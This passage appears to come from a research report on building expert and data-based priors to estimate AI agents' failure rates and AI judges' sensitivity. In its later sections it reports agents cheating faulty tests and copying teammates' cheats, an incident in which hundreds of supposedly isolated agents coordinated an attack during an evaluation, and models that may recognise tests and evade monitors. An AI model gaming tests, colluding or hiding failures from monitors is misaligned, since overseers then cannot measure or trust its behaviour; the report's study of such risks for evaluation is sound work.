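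If the two experts above still disagree after the discussion, the analyst could average either their distributions or their percentiles. Averaging the distributions gives a 90% range of 6% to 60%, with one peak near each expert's estimate and only about a 1% probability between 25% and 40%. Averaging the percentiles gives a median of 32.5% and a 90% range of 22.5% to 42.5%, which puts most of the probability where neither expert thought the truth was likely to be. The averaged distributions therefore represent the disagreement much better.

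Soares and colleagues suggest that group discussion may help when evidence is so scarce that the experts need to pool what they know, and that separate judgements are better when the decision-maker wants to see the full extent of the disagreement. They also found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one protocol to another in health care, though advocates of Cooke's model point to a large collection of past studies.

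### Asking about things that experts have seen

Experts see a judge catch some failures and miss others, but they never observe its sensitivity directly. An analyst can therefore ask them about a count: "If a reviewer found 20 failures, how many would the judge have flagged?" An expert whose beliefs about sensitivity match a beta(22, 5.5) distribution should give a 95% range of 11 to 20 for that count.

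This range is wider than the expert's range for the sensitivity, because the number of catches in 20 cases also varies by chance. An analyst who read the answer as a sensitivity of 55% to 100% would give the expert's opinion less than half its proper weight. Asking about 100 failures reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Sometimes experts know how a whole system performs but not how its parts do. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) uses what they know about the system to estimate how the parts perform. In one example, a fruit-picking robot moves into position, which succeeds 90% of the time, and then tries to pick. If the pick fails, the robot either starts again or gives up. Engineers may have no idea how often a single pick fails (x) or how often the robot tries again afterwards (r), but they can remember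 that about 80% of some 200 missions succeeded and that a mission took 4.75 seconds on average.

The success rate of a mission depends on the two unknowns:

success rate = 0.9(1 − x) / (1 − 0.9xr)

The numerator is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and 0.9xr is the chance that an attempt ends in a retry. A similar formula gives the average time. A success rate of 80% and an average time of 4.75 seconds together imply that about 32% of picks fail and the robot retries after about 81% of failures.

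The engineers are uncertain about the success rate and the time, so Gerasimou and Zhao represent each by a distribution. A search algorithm then tries beta distributions for x and r, simulates the missions' success rates and times, and measures how far the results are from what the engineers said. It keeps the closest distributions and varies them to find better ones. The engineers can use the resulting priors to predict quantities they never recorded, such as a mission's energy use.

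In a controlled test with one unknown, the method's average predictions were within 0.004 of the correct values. But Gerasimou and Zhao calculated those values from the same assumed success rate that they gave the method, so the test checks the calculation and not whether engineers remember success rates accurately.

The method also needs enough different kinds of observations. If the engineers remembered only the 80% success rate, the share of picks that fail could be anywhere from 11% (if the robot never retries) to 56% (if it always does). Similarly, a judge's usual flag rate depends on both its sensitivity and the failure rate, so the analyst has to ask about observations that isolate one of them, such as how many deliberately planted failures the judge has caught.

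Researchers can also build a prior without asking experts any questions. In *Utilising Deep Learning to Elicit Expert Uncertainty*, Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2025) used 3,152 images of colon tissue, each labelled with the majority diagnosis of seven pathologists. They trained a neural network to predict the diagnosis, then ran it repeatedly on an image with random parts of the network switched off. They used the spread of its answers to form a beta distribution for that image. This method spares experts from hypothetical questions, but the network models how pathologists decide, so it will copy any mistake that most of them make.

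### When one belief depends on another

Even good priors for the failure rate, the sensitivity and the specificity can misrepresent what the experts believe if the analyst treats them as independent. Analysts usually assume independence, as Joseph and colleagues did for the refugees, because it requires no further questions. But a judge with strict instructions will probably catch more failures and raise more false alarms, so high sensitivity tends to go with low specificity. Sensitivity may also depend on the failure rate. If developers have fixed an agent's obvious faults, the few failures that remain may be the hardest to spot.

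Suppose the experts think the judge in the running example is equally likely to be lenient, with S = 0.6 and C = 0.995, or strict, with S = 0.9 and C = 0.985. If the judge flags 2% of runs, the failure rate is 2.5% if it is lenient and 0.6% if it is strict. Independent priors on S and C with the same values would give half of their probability to two combinations that the experts don't believe in, one with the higher value of both and one with the lower value of both. With a flat prior on the failure rate and unlimited data, the probability that the agent fails on more than 2% of its tasks is 60% under the experts' actual beliefs but only 30% under the independent priors.

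An analyst can ask the expert about dependence directly: "Suppose you learned that the specificity was above your median estimate. How likely is it that the sensitivity is above your median too?" If the two are independent, the answer is 50%. The SHELF software can link two separate distributions through a Gaussian copula, a formula that needs only one correlation. An answer of 30% then corresponds to a correlation of about −0.59.

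It is often easier to ask experts why sensitivity depends on the failure rate. In SHELF's "extension" method, experts judge one quantity, then judge a second given values of the first. They might begin with the share of failures that are blatant. If the judge catches 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones, its overall sensitivity is 84% when four fifths of failures are blatant and 67.5% when half are. The experts can then say how that share is likely to change as the failure rate falls, which gives the link between failure rate and sensitivity.

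O'Hagan describes joint distributions as a challenge for all the leading protocols. The experts who are best at giving ranges also may not be the best at judging dependence. Hanea and Nane mention two studies that found a negative relationship between these skills.

### Spores at the Australian border

Clarke and Jones, in *Bayesian Estimation for Diagnostic Testing of Biosecurity Risk Material*, elicited the prevalence of myrtle rust, a fungal disease that threatens eucalypts and related trees. They wanted to know how often its spores reached Australia on cut flowers from Colombia and Ecuador, air passengers from several regions, and cargo containers from Central and South America. Inspectors vacuumed dust from all three, and two laboratories tested it for the fungus's DNA. The laboratories sometimes disagreed, so at least one was making mistakes.

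Thirteen people estimated what proportion of objects on each route carried spores. Seven had done research on the fungus. The other six worked on biosecurity or conservation more generally, and Clarke and Jones included them because diverse groups tend to make better judgements. All of them received information about where the fungus lives, which plants it infects and where the samples came from.

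Each participant gave four numbers for each route: a lower estimate, an upper estimate, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lay between the first two. Participants could choose their own confidence level instead of having to think in terms of 95%, so Clarke and Jones had to rescale the ranges to a common level, which they set at 80%. For example, if someone gives a range of 2% to 20%, with a best estimate of 8% and 60% confidence, the range extends 6 percentage points below the best estimate and 12 above. Multiplying both distances by 80/60 gives a range of 0% to 24%. Clarke and Jones then averaged the lower, upper and best estimates across the thirteen participants and fitted a beta distribution to the averages.

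The researchers had mixed samples of known status in with the real ones, without telling the laboratories which were which. They used the results as priors for the laboratories' sensitivity and specificity, so they did not need expert opinion on these. Because both laboratories used the same type of test, the main analysis allowed for them making the same errors.

| Route | Experts' prior: median and 80% range | Estimate after the tests, with 95% interval | Same, with a flat prior on prevalence |
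|---|---|---|---|
| Cut flowers | 5% (0–41%) | 1.1% (0.1–4.7%) | 1.2% (0.1–5.1%) |
| Air passengers | 11% (1–38%) | 1.4% (0.1–5.0%) | 1.1% (0.1–4.5%) |
| Cargo containers | 10% (3–46%) | 5.6% (0.7–16.1%) | 4.5% (0.4–14.7%) |

The thirteen participants had little influence on the results. Their ranges were wide, and the samples of known status had already provided the information about accuracy that the field tests could not, so the data could largely determine the prevalence. The priors on the laboratories' accuracy had more influence. Replacing them with flat priors widened the interval for the first laboratory's sensitivity on passenger samples from 62–91% to 21–91%. Assuming the two laboratories erred independently would have roughly doubled the estimate for containers, to 11%.

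Expert opinion might have been most useful for estimating the laboratories' accuracy. The samples of known status consisted of spores on clean filter paper, while the real samples contained dirt, which can stop the test from working. Clarke and Jones think the dirt probably lowered the sensitivity somewhat, but they had no measurements on samples with as much dirt as the real ones. They could have asked people who run such tests how many of 100 contaminated samples a laboratory would miss.

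## How accurate elicited probabilities have proved

People who run a laboratory test may be willing to say how many of 100 dirty samples it would miss, but if they are wrong and the data do not identify the model, their mistakes carry over into the estimate. Researchers have therefore tested experts on questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. Most individual experts are overconfident or otherwise badly calibrated. Groups do considerably better, though their members can all be wrong in the same direction, as happened with several groups that forecast AI progress.

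### Experts on their own

The seed questions in Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their past accuracy, have produced a large record of how accurate elicited probabilities have been. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 panels from 2006 onwards, in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 seed questions from their own fields.

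An article in Resources magazine reports that about three quarters of these experts failed a calibration test at the 5% level, doing so badly that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly less than one time in twenty. Colson and Cooke (2018) similarly found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 of the panels were statistically accurate.

The test is fairly lenient when there are only about ten questions, because an expert must make large errors to fail. Under Cooke's formula, an expert whose 90% ranges miss four of ten answers, two on each side, can still pass with a score of 0.10. A fifth miss lowers the score to about 0.01. An expert whose ranges are wide enough can also fail if nearly all the answers lie on the same side of the medians.

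Errors of this size should greatly reduce the weight of a prior. If ranges like the McGill panel's 65% to 95% for the sensitivity of serology contain the true value only half the time, the resulting prior should carry the weight of about three past cases instead of 27.

### Do performance weights help?

Averaging the experts' distributions corrects much of the overconfidence, because disagreement between experts makes the averaged distribution wider. Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions is meant to improve on this simple average. An expert may have done well on those questions by luck, so a fair test of the weights needs different questions.

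Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which a panel with ten questions has 45. They scored each combined distribution by multiplying its calibration score by its informativeness. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided would be less than one in five million.

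Performance weights did better overall than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), an earlier analysis of 33 panels, found that performance weights roughly doubled the informativeness score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. In the 49 panels, their calibration was slightly worse, with an average score on the test questions of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

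If each test uses two or three questions and the misses fall evenly above and below the ranges, we would expect a score of roughly 0.54 from 90% ranges that contain the truth nearly nine times in ten, and roughly 0.43 from 90% ranges that contain it about three times in four.

Halving the width of the ranges is worth that loss for many purposes. It is less worthwhile for a judge's sensitivity, because the evaluation data cannot show that the range was too narrow. An analyst with no labels might therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

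Choosing between these two methods matters less than avoiding a third, averaging the experts' percentiles. Colson and Cooke report that the resulting distributions failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 panels.

Performance weights also help more when the panel has at least one well-calibrated expert. They typically gave a combined score 2.1 times as high as equal weights did when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as high when it was below 0.5.

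### The critics and the reply

Critics of the classical model doubted that its advantage would carry over to new questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and predicted its answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 panels, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 28 panels and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the analysis to 40.

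Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If an expert does well on nine questions and badly on the tenth, leaving out the tenth raises the expert's weight, so the expert has the most influence on the question they got wrong. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those already published for the same panels. Their own method, which sets aside a fifth of the questions, favoured performance weights in 26 of 33 later panels.

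The reply is convincing on the points it addresses, and the later panels were better documented than the early ones the critics had to use. But Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both favourable analyses, so an independent analysis of the newer panels would be valuable.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. For each seed question, they randomly shuffled the answers among the panel's members. If the experts differed only in luck, the best member of a shuffled panel should score about as well as the best member of the real one. On several such measures, the real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than expected by chance, with p-values between about one in a million and one in a trillion.

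Some people are therefore consistently better calibrated than others, at least across one set of questions in their own field. An analyst can use seed questions to identify these people, but to get a prior for a judge's sensitivity from them, the analyst still has to assume that they are well calibrated about sensitivity too.

### Rates that somebody later measured

One of Cooke's panels faced a question similar to the kind this report considers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200 (1.8%), but the average of the experts' medians was 533 (4.7%). When Cooke and colleagues instead combined the experts' full distributions, the median was quite close to 200, whether they weighted the experts equally or by performance. A few very high estimates can raise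 an average a lot while barely changing the median of a combined distribution.

Across the 49 panels, the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the true value as the median of their combined distribution with equal weights, and 1.65 times as far as the median with performance weights. Asking experts for ranges therefore also improves the best single estimate, if the analyst combines their distributions before taking the median.

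But for the *Salmonella* question, the experts estimated only the share of positive tests, which is like the 2% flag rate in the running example. To estimate the share of samples that really contained the bacteria, they would also have had to judge how many contaminated samples the test missed.

Researchers can score an expert panel only on quantities that someone measures. Colson and Cooke point out that the questions a panel meets to answer rarely get a measured answer, which is why people consult experts about them. To score experts on a test's sensitivity, researchers would need a set of known positives, which would let them measure the sensitivity directly. Success on seed questions is therefore only indirect evidence that experts can judge what share of positives a test misses.

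The Australian study of myrtle rust provides another indirect check, on estimates of prevalence. If the flat-prior estimates from the laboratory tests are about right, the participants' medians for the three routes were two to ten times too high, although their wide 80% ranges contained all three laboratory estimates. The average guess for *Salmonella* was also too high. Two examples are too few to show that people generally overestimate rare events, but they are a reason for caution about any single best guess of a small rate.

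### Forecasts of AI progress

AI experts have a record too, although it concerns what future systems will be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). They made predictions about AI, climate technology and several threats to humanity. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

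| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four results are not independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all of them. Both groups were too optimistic about other technologies, however. Specialists expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Raising every technology forecast would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

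The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions. They were about as accurate as the specialists over all 38 questions, but clearly less accurate on AI. Weighting experts by their record is therefore risky, because skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so the short-term results did not show whose long-term views to trust.

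The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This supports the last step of IDEA, in which the analyst combines the experts' private estimates, but it does not show whether the discussion beforehand helps. In Cooke's panels, the advantage of performance weights depended more on the quality of the best expert than on whether experts met as a group or answered separately.

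In June 2025, the institute started a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and it rewards them for accuracy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report what the experts predicted for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the best model had then scored 19%. The question asked for the highest score any model would have reached by each date:

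| By the end of | Median forecast | Typical expert's middle 50% range | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | about 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | at least 94% |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | at least 94% |

Todd (2026) reports the outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. A model had reached 94% by September 2026, so the final score for the later dates cannot be lower than that. The typical expert had given only about a one-in-four chance that any model would pass 93% by the end of 2030.

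Forecasts made later were also too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute reports a survey from November and December 2025 about a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%.

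In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the increase predicted for the whole year had already happened.

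Other forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from another survey with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best model scored 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

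Some of the largest errors are in the longest-range forecasts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. But he notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by then.

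### From forecasts to failure rates

The panel had to forecast what developers would build over several years, and much of its error came from underestimating how fast they would improve their models. An engineer estimating the sensitivity of an existing judge doesn't have to predict future progress and can look at examples of the judge's verdicts. However, the engineer may never find out the judge's actual sensitivity, whereas anyone can look up the best FrontierMath score.

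The forecasts don't show which way experts would err about failure rates either. Suppose the judge in the running example raises no false alarms and catches 80% of failures. Experts who underestimate new models might put its sensitivity at 50%, which would raise the estimated failure rate from 2.5% to 4%. But if they also underestimate how well a new agent can hide its misbehaviour, they might overestimate the judge's sensitivity, and the estimated failure rate would be too low. An analyst therefore cannot correct a prior on sensitivity just by assuming that AI is better than experts think.

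Consulting more people does not remove an error they share. The FrontierMath forecasts were too low even though the panel had hundreds of members with varied backgrounds. Consulting more experts does help measure how much they disagree. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A prior from one randomly chosen expert would, on average, leave out about half of that variation.

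### When experts do well

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are much better calibrated than most of Cooke's experts. *The knowability of the future* (2026) analyses about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds that the market probabilities were highly calibrated, so events with a market probability of 70% happened about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that the researchers also found systematic errors in some areas with serious consequences. Calibration can be good across a million contracts but poor in a small group of them.

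Traders in these markets can bet on many similar questions and find out whether they were right, sometimes within hours. Regional specialists usually get much less of this practice. *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, from the Institute for Progress, describes 2005 research in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that these specialists predicted events in their own region little better than random guessing would. Knowing a lot about a subject evidently does not make someone good at assigning probabilities to it.

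Feedback seems to have helped Todd, a member of the institute's panel. Todd's early forecasts fell halfway between the older, slower trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. After seeing how the models did in 2025, Todd adjusted to the faster trend and reports being more accurate since. One person's account is weak evidence, but AI forecasting systems can get the same kind of feedback on a far larger scale. Developers can give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it to predict what happened next, and use its mistakes to improve it. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of these systems won a seasonal forecasting tournament against hundreds of entrants in September 2026.

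Experience is most useful when the future resembles the past. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. AI progress, however, sped up, and forecasters who relied on the older trend gave forecasts that were too low. Events further in the future are also harder to forecast, although skill can partly make up for this. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, also described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

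These comparisons support the usual advice to trust experts most when they have judged many similar cases, learned the results quickly, and worked with a process that changes little. But prediction markets combine all of these advantages with financial rewards and the pooled opinions of many traders, so their success does not show how much each factor contributes.

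## Whether expert priors can be credible for AI failure rates

Whether experts are credible depends on whether they are estimating the false alarm rate, the failure rate or the judge's sensitivity. Traders in a prediction market soon find out whether they were right, but an engineer who supplies priors for an AI evaluation gets that kind of feedback on some of these quantities and hardly any on others.

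### What experts have to go on

Estimating the number of false alarms requires the least expert opinion, because a reviewer can remove them by reading the 100 flagged transcripts in the running example. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that some tasks in safety research have no clear criteria and that people judge them in systematically flawed ways. Deciding whether an agent exceeded a vague instruction may be one of these tasks, so the reviewer can still make mistakes, but anyone who doubts the reviewer can read the same transcripts.

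Experts may have a base rate to work from, which is the rate at which similar systems failed in the past. If audits of three earlier versions of the agent found failures on 1%, 2% and 4% of tasks, experts can start from those figures and discuss what has changed since. Their estimate may be poor, but a later audit can measure its error.

Sensitivity is the hardest of the three. Developers can plant failures of kinds they already know about and count how many the judge catches. This does not show how common other kinds of failure are or how many of them the judge catches. If the judge catches 95% of failures like the planted ones and 10% of all others, its overall sensitivity is 78% when 80% of real failures resemble the planted ones, but about 36% when 30% do.

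A judge can be very good at catching a known kind of failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to write code that cheated the test. An AI reviewer of the agents' code approved only one of 172 cheats. But all the cheats exploited a faulty test, which is a narrow kind of failure.

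Planted failures may also differ from real ones in ways that people overlook. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The experiment measured copying, not detection, but an AI judge might also respond differently to the two kinds of cheat.

Nobody has a record of how often judges catch failures that people have not yet recognised, because a missed failure is recorded only when someone recognises it. The closest substitute is a list of problems that were discovered late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a report by the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in which Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological risks. A list of such cases would help experts imagine what a judge might miss,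 but it would leave out everything that is still undiscovered.

OpenAI tested its monitor on kinds of misbehaviour that the instructions did not mention. This test is another substitute, but it too used failures that the staff could already recognise.

### What researchers have asked AI experts

Three projects from 2025 elicited numbers about AI risk. None of them asked for an AI system's failure rate or a judge's sensitivity.

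In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that criminals who had already broken into a large company's systems would succeed in creating and installing malware. The researchers told them that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each of five tasks from Cybench, the set of computer-security challenges, taken in order of difficulty, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Their answers implied a chance of 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

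The study shows how hard it is to assemble a panel. The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of these could not attend, two left halfway through the two-hour workshop, and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded the responses of two experts who had misread the question. The others made different assumptions, for instance about whether the model could solve a task once or every time.

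The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, but for each task the experts had only 7.5 minutes to read about it and make a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimate. The discussion did help correct misunderstandings. For example, one participant lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% afterward.

Discussion also divided the panel. The organisers had split the experts into two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. One group came to believe that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would help criminals a great deal. The other decided that real attacks are too messy for the puzzles to matter much, and gave lower estimates. An expert's final answer may therefore have depended partly on which group the organisers put them in, so agreement within a group was weak evidence that the group was right. A panel on an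 AI judge could easily divide in the same way over whether planted failures resemble real ones.

In December 2025 some of the same researchers published a more thorough procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It also uses IDEA, but it gives experts much more time and adds calibration exercises and superforecasters who question the experts' reasoning. As in the myrtle rust study, each expert gives a best guess and a range with a stated level of confidence. The experts estimate quantities such as the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

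In this method, each draw of the risk simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so it never combines an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next, a combination that neither expert believes in. This approach would also suit priors for a judge, where an analyst could draw a failure rate and a sensitivity from the same expert.

The researchers also tested whether an expert would notice wrong numbers. They altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity reviewer to check all twelve. The reviewer objected to all three altered probabilities. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one person, and the probabilities were about attacks without AI, which can be compared with past incidents. A reviewer would find it much harder to spot a wrong figure for a judge's sensitivity to unfamiliar failures.

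### AI models as the experts

Since suitable people are scarce, some researchers have asked AI models instead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o mini different roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst, and asked each for a probability. The copies then saw a summary of all the answers and could revise their own, for up to five rounds.

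The researchers first tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended, and found it better calibrated than the website's human forecasters. The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that various doubts about the safety case were justified. The panel gave a 69% probability that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and a 19% probability that AI models scheme and get around fine-tuning (the additional training the safety case relies on to reveal what a model can do).

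The 19% is the probability that a doubt is justified, not a failure rate. It is compatible with a model that schemes on every run, or on one run in a million. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, the answers typically varied by about 5 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable but not that it is accurate, since 50 copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. The researchers also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds, whereas Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have been right before.

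Murray, Barrett and colleagues used a smaller panel of five simulated cybersecurity specialists with detailed backgrounds. The panel's estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. But the two human groups disagreed, so this match is weak evidence of accuracy.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that 22 specialists at a workshop raised doubts about every kind of expert. Few people know both a risk area, such as cyberattacks, and how AI is changing it. Good forecasters are easier to find but may lack the technical knowledge. AI models are cheap and fast, but their answers depend on their training data. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which AI-generated priors were informative but favoured situations well covered in the training data and differed between models.

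They also warn of circularity, because an AI expert has much the same design as the system being assessed. The problem is especially serious for estimates of a judge's sensitivity. If an AI judge misses some kind of failure because of how developers train such models, an AI expert may miss it for the same reason and overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

Jackson and colleagues see elicitation partly as a way to compensate for weak evaluations, but they note that experts struggle to give informed answers without data to start from. Experts may therefore have the least to contribute where evaluations are weakest.

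### Priors from past evaluations

A more optimistic approach is to build the prior from earlier results and give it little weight. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, did this for a competition to predict how often an AI system would succeed on a benchmark. They used millions of public results to find a typical success rate m for each model, or for all models if there was too little data on that one. They gave m the weight of only two observations. After n results on the new benchmark, s of them successes, the predicted success rate is

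(2m + s) / (2 + n)

With 31 results, the prior contributes 6% of the prediction. The method had an average squared error of 0.188 in the competition, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

The method's accuracy came mostly from the new results. In a separate test on 79 combinations of a system and a benchmark, the error was 0.253 before any new results were included, slightly worse than always predicting 50%. After 31 results it fell to 0.174. Averaged over all stages, starting every prediction at 50% worked as well as starting from the past success rate. Giving the past rate the weight of 32 observations made the predictions considerably worse. But this was a limited test of model-specific records, because the method had to use the average for all models in 46 of the 79 combinations.

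A weak prior is safe when each new result shows whether the system succeeded, because a few dozen results can correct a bad starting point. Unlabelled flags do not correct a prior on sensitivity in this way. Suppose the experts' best guess for the sensitivity is 80% and the analyst gives it the weight of two past failures, which makes the prior beta(1.6, 0.4). In the running example, with every flag confirmed, a flat prior on the failure rate and unlimited data, the probability that the agent fails on more than 5% of tasks is about 29%. Under beta(8, 2), which has the same mean but the weight of ten failures, that probability is about 1%. The weaker prior is more cautious but leaves the developer without a clear answer, and a stronger one needs evidence to justify its weight.

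Other researchers try to predict failures before a model exists. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests leading AI models on over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data would make a failure, such as deception or flattery, noticeably more common. The models did poorly when asked directly. For a random pair of cases, one in which the failure became more common and one in which it did not, they assigned a higher probability to the first between 48% and 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

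Breaking the question into parts worked better. An AI model read the training data and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often the same failure had increased in weaker models and how prone the new model already was to that failure. This method ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, even though the five test models were stronger than any used to fit the formula.

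The result suggests that experts should also start from a base rate and then adjust it for specific reasons, instead of giving one overall impression. But the method predicts only whether a failure will become more common, while a prior on prevalence is an estimate of how common it is. The researchers also measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in practice. When they used the ratings to remove harmful examples from real training data, the resulting models usually answered the multiple-choice questions better, but their behaviour in test conversations improved little.

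### When past rates do not carry over

A model's failure rate can change greatly with its surroundings. Only 7% of Vaid's agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating in both cases. An analyst who had watched 100 agents work alone and seen seven cheat might have used beta(7, 93) as a prior, with a 95% range of about 3% to 13%, which would have been badly wrong for the team.

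Much smaller changes also affected cheating. When the instructions included one extra sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a comparable group without it. The model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a model from OpenAI.

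A base rate can still be useful if experts know which circumstances matter. Among Vaid's agents that saw only honest work from their teammates, 4% cheated. If a share r of agents will see an accepted cheat, the overall rate should be about 94% × r + 4% × (1 − r). This is 8.5% if r is 5%, and 31% if r is 30%. An expert could estimate r from how the developer plans to use the agents, but few experts would have known to estimate it before the experiment.

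Failures that spread also make past experience less informative than it looks. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A beta prior treats every past run as independent. If the correlation between any two agents in such a network were only 0.1, the formula for repeated ratings would count all 256 runs as about ten independent ones.

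The problem also occurs outside experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

AI systems also change faster than experts expect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. By the time experts have gained experience with one agent and one judge, the developer may have replaced both. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore suggested updating estimates whenever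 a much more capable model appears, as well as on fixed dates.

More troublingly, a system may hide its failures. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand how developers monitor them. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will fail less often in evaluation than in real use. A model that also knows what the monitor looks for could reduce the monitor's sensitivity. Both effects make flags rarer, as a real improvement would.

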